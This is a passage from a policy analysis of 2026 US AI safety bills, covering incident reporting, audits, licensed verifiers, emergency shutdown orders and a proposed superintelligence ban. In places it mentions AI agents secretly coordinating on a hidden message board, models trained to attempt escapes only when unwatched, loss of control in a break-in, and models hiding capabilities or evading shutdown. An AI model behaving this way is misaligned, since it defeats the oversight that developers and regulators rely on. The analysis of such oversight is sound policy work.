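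Mandatory reporting might also change how companies train their models. *Congress moves at tech pace* expects that companies tired of reporting escapes would try to build models that do not attempt them. It warns that a company could also accidentally teach a model to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching. Both outcomes would reduce the number of reports. The deception definition is partly a safeguard against the second, but a developer can report only the deception it finds.

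### Near misses and incidents a developer should have noticed

Trahan's November revisions would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. According to Targeted News Service, she released them as a section-by-section summary, with the full bill text to follow.

Under the July bill, the 72-hour period starts only when a developer learns the relevant facts. A developer that knows the facts can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but it can avoid learning them by not monitoring its models. If a company's logs had recorded agents posting to a secret message board for two weeks and nobody had read them, the period would not have started. Under a "should have known" rule, the company could already be in breach. Such a rule would remove the July bill's incentive to monitor models poorly, but regulators would have to decide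 how much monitoring to expect from a company with three safety engineers and from one with three hundred.

Reporting near misses would help with cases like the virus instructions above, where a safeguard fails but luck or quick work prevents harm. It could also cover agents that plan an attack but are stopped by the last safeguard. Near misses are hard to define, though. If every blocked jailbreak counted as one, the revisions would bring back the many trivial reports that the July bill avoided. A rule limited to events that could plausibly have become one of the four kinds of incident would be easier to manage.

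In aviation, pilots and others who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss almost always receive immunity from discipline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so they have little reason to hide it. If an AI company feared a fine or a lawsuit whenever it described its own mistake, its lawyers would write the report, and the government would learn less from it.

### Two earlier transparency bills

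In November 2023, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), nearly three years before they began negotiating over catastrophic risks. The bill covered AI systems according to their use and had no compute threshold. It would have required companies using AI for important decisions about housing, jobs or credit, for example, to send the Commerce Department reports on the system's design and safety plans. Systems in a higher category, including some used to run critical infrastructure, would have needed a risk assessment before release. The Commerce Department would have set testing standards for these systems, and companies would have certified their own compliance.

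Under the FRONTIER Act, companies write most of the standard and outsiders check whether they follow it, which is almost the reverse of the 2023 bill. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a company had complied with a bad standard. The 2023 bill's weakness was that a company could have certified itself too generously, even if the standard was good.

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023 to have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for what developers disclose about general-purpose models, including their training data, limitations and performance on standard tests. The information would have helped people who wanted to know whether a company had used their copyrighted work, or why a chatbot gave biased answers. The FRONTIER Act would not require model reports to cover training data. The 2023 bill had no equivalent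 of a safety framework, but the SAFE AI Act, which Beyer now sponsors, would require one.

Both 2023 bills lapsed with the 118th Congress.

### Who should set the standard

Critics of self-written frameworks object that a company will choose a standard it can already meet. They also see a conflict of interest, because the developer receives the revenue from releasing a risky model while other people would suffer most of the harm if something went wrong. Even honest executives may therefore accept more risk than the public would.

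On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked that any federal framework empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory safety standards. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

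The letter concerned the Senate's negotiations and did not mention the FRONTIER Act. One signatory, Public Knowledge, had already endorsed that bill, according to a Trahan press release archived by Capitol Releases. A group can support the FRONTIER Act as an improvement on no law and still want government standards. In another release archived there, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI similarly called the Act the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere but said it had flaws he wanted fixed.

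ARI applied the objection to the FRONTIER Act. It argued that the bill leaves companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. ARI credited the sponsors with including a power to halt deployment, but the government would use that power only after the company had decided to release the model. Representative Jacobs made the same complaint about current practice when she announced the SAFE AI Act, saying that "the companies write their own rules".

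The main reply is that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. A company can revise its own framework in a week, while an agency usually needs months to change a regulation and Congress may take years to amend a law. If Congress had required every model to refuse 99 per cent of a set list of questions about pathogens, companies would have trained their models to refuse those questions, and regulators would have learned very little from the score about questions worded differently. Anderljung and colleagues raised this danger of locking in poor methods. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act partly because it sees a widening gap between what models can do and people's ability to control them.

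This is a good argument against putting detailed tests in a statute, but a much weaker one against government thresholds based on outcomes. A rule against companies releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon would not become obsolete when testing methods improved. Companies and verifiers could keep changing how they measure that help, and the government would decide how much was too much. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also seem to think binding requirements can keep up, since Jacobs described their bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

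The FRONTIER Act as written would let the Under Secretary put outcome thresholds in the minimum requirements and revise them at each yearly review, which would meet much of the coalition's demand. But another Under Secretary could satisfy the same provision with a list of headings that every framework must include. If Congress wants outcome thresholds, it will have to require them in the bill.

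## Independent audits and verification

A developer that writes its own safety framework may break its own rules or follow rules that are too weak. The FRONTIER Act would have a different outsider check for each problem. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to find out whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

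Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, has promised not to release any model that reaches its biology threshold. An auditor would check Corvane's test results and release decisions against that promise, and could report full compliance even if the threshold were far too high. An IVO, however, would have to consider whether the threshold made sense.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
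|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Government licence | Not needed | Needed |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in each other, and no payment by result | Regulations to set the rules |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
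| Protection from lawsuits | None | Broad immunity |

### The yearly compliance audit

The bill text linked from LegiScan requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor the amount may depend on the result.

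The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, along with unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since an auditor's laptop would be a target for theft. But the bill does not require them to be proportionate, and an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding months later. An IVO would be better protected, because its client may impose only "reasonable" protocols that are "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its work in its report.

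The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material departures, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which names the people who worked on the audit and describes their methods and any conflicts of interest.

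Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about which version the government sees. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security access to the redacted report on request, but the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This clause would be a good one to clarify first. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted some of its auditing provisions clarified, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favourable reactions published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office in July 2026.

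The first audits might also reveal little, because a developer must retain its auditor by the date its framework is due, when there is hardly any record of compliance to examine. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### Licensing the verifiers

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that they worked, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also list the qualifications of the organisation's staff and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the Act's standard. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on these decisions.

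No testing method can guarantee such a result, so a strict Under Secretary could refuse every applicant. That would stop the scheme, because very large developers do not need an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing regulations but no deadline for granting a licence. Even an Under Secretary willing to grant licences might be slow, because the new office would have to write its other compulsory rules in the same 180 days. Congress could avoid an indefinite delay by setting a date after which a federal agency would do the assessments itself.

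The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan turns out to be misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it loses its independence. Obsolete methods and breaches of its legal duties are also grounds for revocation.

The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO can show that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it might also lead a cautious one to recommend every precaution it could think of, to protect itself if something went wrong.

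### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose the Act becomes law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary grants the first licence on 1 February 2028. Corvane, by now a very large developer, has until 1 February 2029 to retain an IVO. The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. If its first report arrives on 1 August 2029, nearly two and a half years after enactment, the steps are as follows:

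1. On 1 August, the IVO sends the report to Corvane and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The report describes the IVO's methods, any weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. Its lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.
2. By 15 August, Corvane tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
3. By 22 August, the IVO gives Corvane a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
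4. By 31 August, Corvane sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary of the IVO's report and a redacted copy.

The next regular report is due by 1 February 2030, but the IVO must report sooner if new information overturns its conclusions. If it determines on 1 October that a modified model can get around safeguards the IVO approved in August, it must send a supplemental report by 8 October. Corvane then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. Corvane must file its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary by 29 October.

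If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The Under Secretary can also require an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to check whether another assessor reaches the same findings. These duties all cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

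This procedure does not require Corvane to make the corrections. Corvane must describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", but it could reply that it intends to take none. The IVO would call that reply inadequate and the Under Secretary would receive the opinion, but Corvane could continue unless the danger was imminent.

Public pressure might not help much either, because Corvane has to publish the IVO's report but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Readers could learn in August that the IVO wanted stronger filters but not find out until February whether Corvane had installed them. They might learn neither if Corvane redacted the details. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general may challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the bill permits the redaction.

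### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO would judge a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each of them is. The most natural way to apply the definition is to multiply the probability of each catastrophe by the harm it would cause, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits:

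expected benefits > sum of (probability × harm) for every catastrophic risk

The numbers below are invented. A model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits a year. Its only catastrophic risk is that it helps a terrorist release an engineered virus that kills one million people. At $10 million per life, which is close to the values federal agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the harm would be $10 trillion.

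| Estimated chance in a year | Expected harm | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | No |

The verdict depends on whether the assessor puts the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic above or below 1 in 500. There are no records of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate that probability, so an assessor would have to infer it from test results, the number of people who might attempt such an attack, and the difficulty of the steps a model cannot help with. Two competent assessors could study the same evidence and arrive at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. The expected harm would be $5 billion on the lower estimate and $50 billion on the higher one, so the first assessor would pass the model and the second would fail it.

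The estimate of benefits can change the result just as much. If an assessor expected the model to speed up medical research and valued its benefits at $500 billion a year, the standard would allow anything below a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a million deaths, which few people would call acceptable. But if a rival already sold a model that was nearly as good, the extra benefit might be only $1 billion, and the chance would have to be below 1 in 10,000. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models cannot provide.

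Because the definition compares totals, it does not clearly require cheap precautions. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and a $50 million filter would halve it, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The filter is worth buying, but the model meets the standard without it because its $20 billion in expected benefits already exceeds the $10 billion in expected harm. A better standard would also require any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

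The comparison also favours release because it includes every anticipated benefit but only those harms that meet the bill's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. An assessor could count the money a model saves businesses, but not the jobs it eliminates or the many small frauds it makes easier.

The test still has some merit. A fixed limit on risk could block a model that would save far more lives than it endangered, and a developer that had to defend its probabilities would at least have to state them. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common method of counting benefits and a range instead of a single figure for each probability. Readers could then see whether a model passed comfortably or only under the most optimistic assumptions.

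The uncertainty also weakens the threat of an IVO losing its licence. If an IVO put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the disaster happened, the estimate might have been badly wrong, or it might have been right and an unlikely event occurred. To revoke the licence, the Under Secretary would need other evidence that the IVO's work was poor.

### The June draft and the November revisions

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, shows that the June draft already included the benefit test, but a single licensed body would have done most of the checking. Cybersecurity Dive described the IVOs as auditors of companies' compliance with the draft's transparency rules. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

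The July bill extended audits to more companies but required fewer to have the quality of their safeguards assessed. The hypothetical business software company in the coverage section, with $8 billion in revenue over three years, would have needed an IVO under the draft's $500 million revenue test. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need only a compliance auditor, so no licensed outsider would have to assess the quality of its framework. The bill also moved licensing from CAISI to an office that does not yet exist.

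Trahan's November revisions would give the government more control over verification. Her summary proposed four changes, whose effect will depend on the final bill text:

- guaranteed access for evaluators;
- assignment of evaluators by the government;
- a duty on evaluators to recommend corrections;
- federal orders requiring a developer to correct a problem.

Corrective orders would matter most. Under the July bill, the government has few options after a bad report short of an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. If Corvane refused to strengthen weak filters that posed a serious but not immediate danger, a corrective order could require it to. The duty to recommend corrections would support this power, since an official could base an order on a specific recommendation. The July bill includes a place for recommendations in each report and gives IVOs an incentive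 to make them, but does not clearly require any.

Guaranteed access would change legal requirements less, because a very large developer that withheld necessary material would already violate the July bill and risk a fine. But a dispute over what was "reasonably necessary" could last longer than a six-month reporting cycle, so a list of systems and records that evaluators can always see would help.

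### Who chooses the verifier

Having the government assign auditors responds to the most common complaint about private auditing, that the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. An IVO known to be strict might lose clients to a more lenient one. The July bill would not stop Corvane from dismissing its IVO after a critical report and hiring another. Listed companies in the United States must at least disclose when they change financial auditors, along with any recent disagreements with the old one.

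The July bill also omits some obvious protections. It bans paying compliance auditors by result, but not IVOs, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to regulations. Those regulations must require each IVO to report its sources of funding and revenue, and to examine its staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The Under Secretary could also use them to ban payment by result and restrict dismissals, but it would be more reliable to add a sentence to the bill that does both.

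Disclosing an auditor's fees may not be enough to ensure its independence. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and disclosed both figures. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

Experimental evidence suggests that changing who picks the auditor can make audits more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to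 report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole result. Inspectors can also check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Still, the result supports Trahan's change and suggests that she should also have developers pay into a common fund, because an evaluator paid by Corvane has a reason to please it even if the government chose the evaluator.

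### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, two leading developers had voluntarily let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

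OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements weaken the objection that outsiders cannot have deep access without endangering a company's secrets, since two of the companies with the most to lose have judged the risk manageable. On-site staff should also help catch problems that a twice-yearly review could miss, such as a change in a model's behavior during internal use.

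The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements are much weaker evidence that assessors can stay independent of companies that choose them. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot pick them or end their access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and could presumably let the agreements lapse. Both arrangements were less than two months old in early December, too new to show how either company would react to a damaging report. The FRONTIER Act would require every very large developer to give assessors access, and Trahan's revisions would also stop developers from choosing their assessors.

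### A small market with broad immunity

METR appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. An IVO needs people who can evaluate a frontier model, judge a company's management and understand weapons risks. Many people with the right technical skills have worked for the developers, so a strict test of independence could exclude some of the best candidates, but loosening it too far would defeat its purpose. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, as long as they remain responsible for it and the subcontractor follows the same rules.

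With so few IVOs, the threat of revocation might not be credible. If three developers relied on one IVO and the Under Secretary revoked its licence, all three would need a replacement, and the bill gives them no grace period to find one. An official might well tolerate mediocre work therefore. A larger market would make revocation easier, but it would also make it easier for a developer to choose a lenient IVO, so having the government assign IVOs would become more useful as the market grew.

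The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to new entrants and their independence from the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed this as a sign that Congress had remembered the lessons of finance. The GAO can only recommend changes, but its reports would give Congress early warning if there were too few IVOs or if they were growing too close to their clients.

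Supporters of the bill expect the market for verification to work well. In reactions published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that IVOs would let oversight change as fast as the technology, and Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, wanted competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, so it holds them accountable almost entirely through their licences.

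An independent verification organization (IVO) that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims for losses if a catastrophic risk from that model came about. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack therefore could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money might escape liability under this definition. The victim could not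 demand the IVO's internal documents, usually the best evidence of its intentions, until the court had considered a motion to dismiss.

IVOs need some protection from liability. An IVO with $30 million in annual income could not pay a $5 billion judgment and would struggle to buy insurance against one, so without any immunity there might be no applicants. Victims could also still sue the developer. But the immunity removes one of the main reasons for an IVO to be careful, and compliance auditors, who would do similar work for smaller companies, get no such protection. Congress could instead make IVOs liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fees and require them to insure for that amount, which would give insurers a reason to check the IVOs' work.

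## Emergency orders, a duty of care and bans

An auditor or verifier could warn that a model is dangerous, but only the government could order its developer to stop using it. ARI argues that officials must always keep this authority in case private checks fail. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a sample law with emergency powers against imminent AI threats. Zvi discussed the sample law in *RTFB*.

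Five proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model. The table lists them roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Proposal | Reason for stopping a model | What the government could do | Bill text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | Published |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Deaths or damage above a set level, loss of control, or a model hiding abilities or evading shutdown | Order a company to shut down or slow a model | Published |
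| SAFE AI Act, November | "Serious and immediate danger" | Stop a model | Outline only |
| Senate negotiators' plan, September | A judgement that a model is unsafe | Block its release | Never published |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligence, or any one of its listed precursors | Ban the system permanently | Published |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Section 8 of the bill text linked from LegiScan would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer, including the hypothetical research lab with $14 billion in spending and no revenue, which would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

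The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or to versions of a model that lack a particular safeguard, instead of shutting the model down completely. For instance, a developer might keep its chatbot running but have to stop it from answering virology questions from unvetted customers until a better filter is installed.

The Secretary must eventually support the order with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and no assessment is required until the Secretary does. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

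Suppose that in February 2030 Corvane's independent verification organization discovers that its newest model gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and refers the matter to the Secretary. The procedure could run as follows:

1. On 1 March, the Secretary makes a "preliminary determination" and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. Corvane should already have had notice, a hearing of some kind and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give Corvane the chance to fix it promptly afterwards.
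2. By 4 March, the Secretary sends the order and the reasons for it to four congressional committees.
3. By 11 March, Corvane may apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold the hearing and decide, which means 10 April if Corvane applies on the last day.
4. On 15 April, 45 days after service, the provisional order lapses. It lapses earlier if seven days have passed since the hearing decision. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must make the full finding and issue a final order before then.
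5. On 13 July, a final order issued on 14 April lapses. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time from the facts as they then stand.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if Corvane could remove the danger, what Corvane would have to do. The Secretary must rescind the order once Corvane meets the conditions, or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. Corvane can also apply to have the order rescinded and must receive an answer within 14 days.

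At the hearing, the Secretary must show Corvane all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, so Corvane might have to argue before a subordinate of the official who issued the order.

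Corvane cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. After the final order, it can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that leaves most technical judgements to the Secretary.

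These deadlines could also work against the government. If Corvane applies on the tenth day and the hearing takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has at most five days to issue a final order. If the hearing runs past 15 April, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer make it final. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Corvane could then resume using a dangerous model. Congress could avoid this by keeping the provisional order in force until a few days after the hearing decision, with a firm outer limit.

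### Modified copies and released weights

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any model made by modifying the restricted one, including by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs too. Without these rules, Corvane could avoid an order by briefly fine-tuning its model and releasing it under a new name.

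The list of people an order binds is much shorter. It includes the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. If Corvane had published its weights in January, a hospital that downloaded them and ran the model on its own computers would not be acting together with Corvane, so it could keep using the model. If a stranger fine-tuned the weights, the order would cover the resulting model but would not bind the stranger.

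Section 8 does not authorize anyone to recall weights, delete copies or make websites take them down. A website that kept distributing the files with Corvane's cooperation would probably have to stop, but one that had copied them independently could argue that it had nothing to do with Corvane's release.

The Secretary therefore needs to act before an open release, and the bill makes that difficult. A developer need not publish its report on a model until the day it releases the model, so the department might first learn of the model when thousands of people are already downloading it. Large developers' quarterly summaries of internal risks could provide an earlier warning, but smaller developers would not have to send any. Requiring developers to notify the department a few weeks before publishing weights would make the emergency power much more useful.

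### Two broader emergency powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill introduced the same day as the FRONTIER Act, also includes an emergency authority, although King described the FRONTIER Act's as unique. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

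Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists events that could lead to an order under Lieu and Moran's bill, including a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown command, loss of control, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Both figures are far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. An order over the Hugging Face break-in would have been much easier to justify under Lieu and Moran's bill, because loss of control alone could have been enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to show that the agents threatened a catastrophe.

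The Lieu-Moran bill, however, covers fewer companies. It applies to those with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. The research lab with no revenue would be exempt.

The bill would also require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act has no such duty in its emergency section. The requirement is sensible because an order is useless if the company cannot carry it out, and a model running thousands of agents across several data centres may be hard to stop quickly. But developers could not meet it for published weights, since they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Applied strictly, the duty could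 prevent the largest companies from releasing open-weight models.

Representative Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority", which the government could use against a model posing a "serious and immediate danger". Her phrase sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could allow action against smaller dangers than the FRONTIER Act does. Her office promised companies due process, but its announcement left the bill text to specify which official would hold the power, how long an order could last and where a company could appeal.

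### The Senate plan and its duty of care

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar never published a text of their Senate plan, so its terms are known only from their brief statements and from what Senate aides and others told Reuters. According to Stan, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Cruz gave biological and nuclear threats as the catastrophic risks he had in mind.

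A power to block releases would work better than an emergency order against a dangerous open-weight model, because officials could act before anyone had a copy. It could also affect many more models, since nobody would have to show that a disaster was imminent. Such a power would amount to licensing if companies had to wait for permission. If they could release a model unless the government objected in time, it would resemble the December 2024 bill, under which a review office could prohibit a release but its approval was not required.

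The same plan would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under a duty of care, a company has to work out for itself which precautions the danger calls for, whereas with a list of required measures it knows in advance what it must do to comply. A regulator or court may later decide that the company did too little, even if no rule mentioned the precaution it left out.

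American courts have long applied duties of this kind in negligence cases. Judge Learned Hand put the usual reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. In the example from the section on audits, a $50 million filter would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic. The filter reduces the probability by 1 in 2,000, so P × L is $5 billion, a hundred times its cost. A developer that left it out would very likely breach a duty of reasonable care. The same model could pass the FRONTIER Act's benefit test without the filter.

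A duty of care can also adapt as the technology changes. If researchers discovered a better way to stop a model from copying itself, a careful developer would have to consider it without waiting for an agency to amend its rules. The drawback is uncertainty, because two honest companies could disagree about P by a factor of ten, and neither would know whether it had complied until a judge ruled. After an accident, judges and juries also tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

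Negligence law mostly works through lawsuits after somebody is hurt, which is inadequate for catastrophes because no AI company could pay for a million deaths. A duty of care against catastrophic risk would therefore need a public authority to enforce it before anything went wrong. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by combining the duty with a list of approved standards. A company that followed them would be presumed careful unless it ignored a danger that the standards missed.

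The exact wording would also matter, because a sincere but incompetent effort might satisfy a duty to design "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe, as the aides described it, but would not satisfy a duty to take reasonable care.

A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a broader duty. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a requirement that developers prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users in how they design, develop and operate AI platforms. Unlike the Senate negotiators' duty, this would cover ordinary injuries, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself. But it is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because it is owed only to users, and most victims of an engineered virus would never have used the model.

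### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493, would ban companies from building or deploying superintelligence. Their 3 September summary covered AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but the bill they introduced three weeks later seems slightly narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would have to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equalled it would fall outside this part of the definition. The definition also includes any system capable of destroying humanity or taking away its power.

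A separate part of the bill would temporarily halt work on "advanced" AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in most of the other bills. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over this bill's threshold.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline. Government departments almost always have vacancies, so a literal reading of "fully staffed" could prolong the pause for years, and Congress could make it permanent by refusing to fund the department. A fixed deadline for the rules, with a vote in Congress to extend the pause, would give companies more certainty.

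After the pause, companies could develop or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. Roll Call reported that they would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is the strictest licensing scheme among the proposals. The department would also monitor models throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

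### Whether the ban covers today's models

The hardest part of the bill to defend is a separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the ability to:

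- automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of these traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

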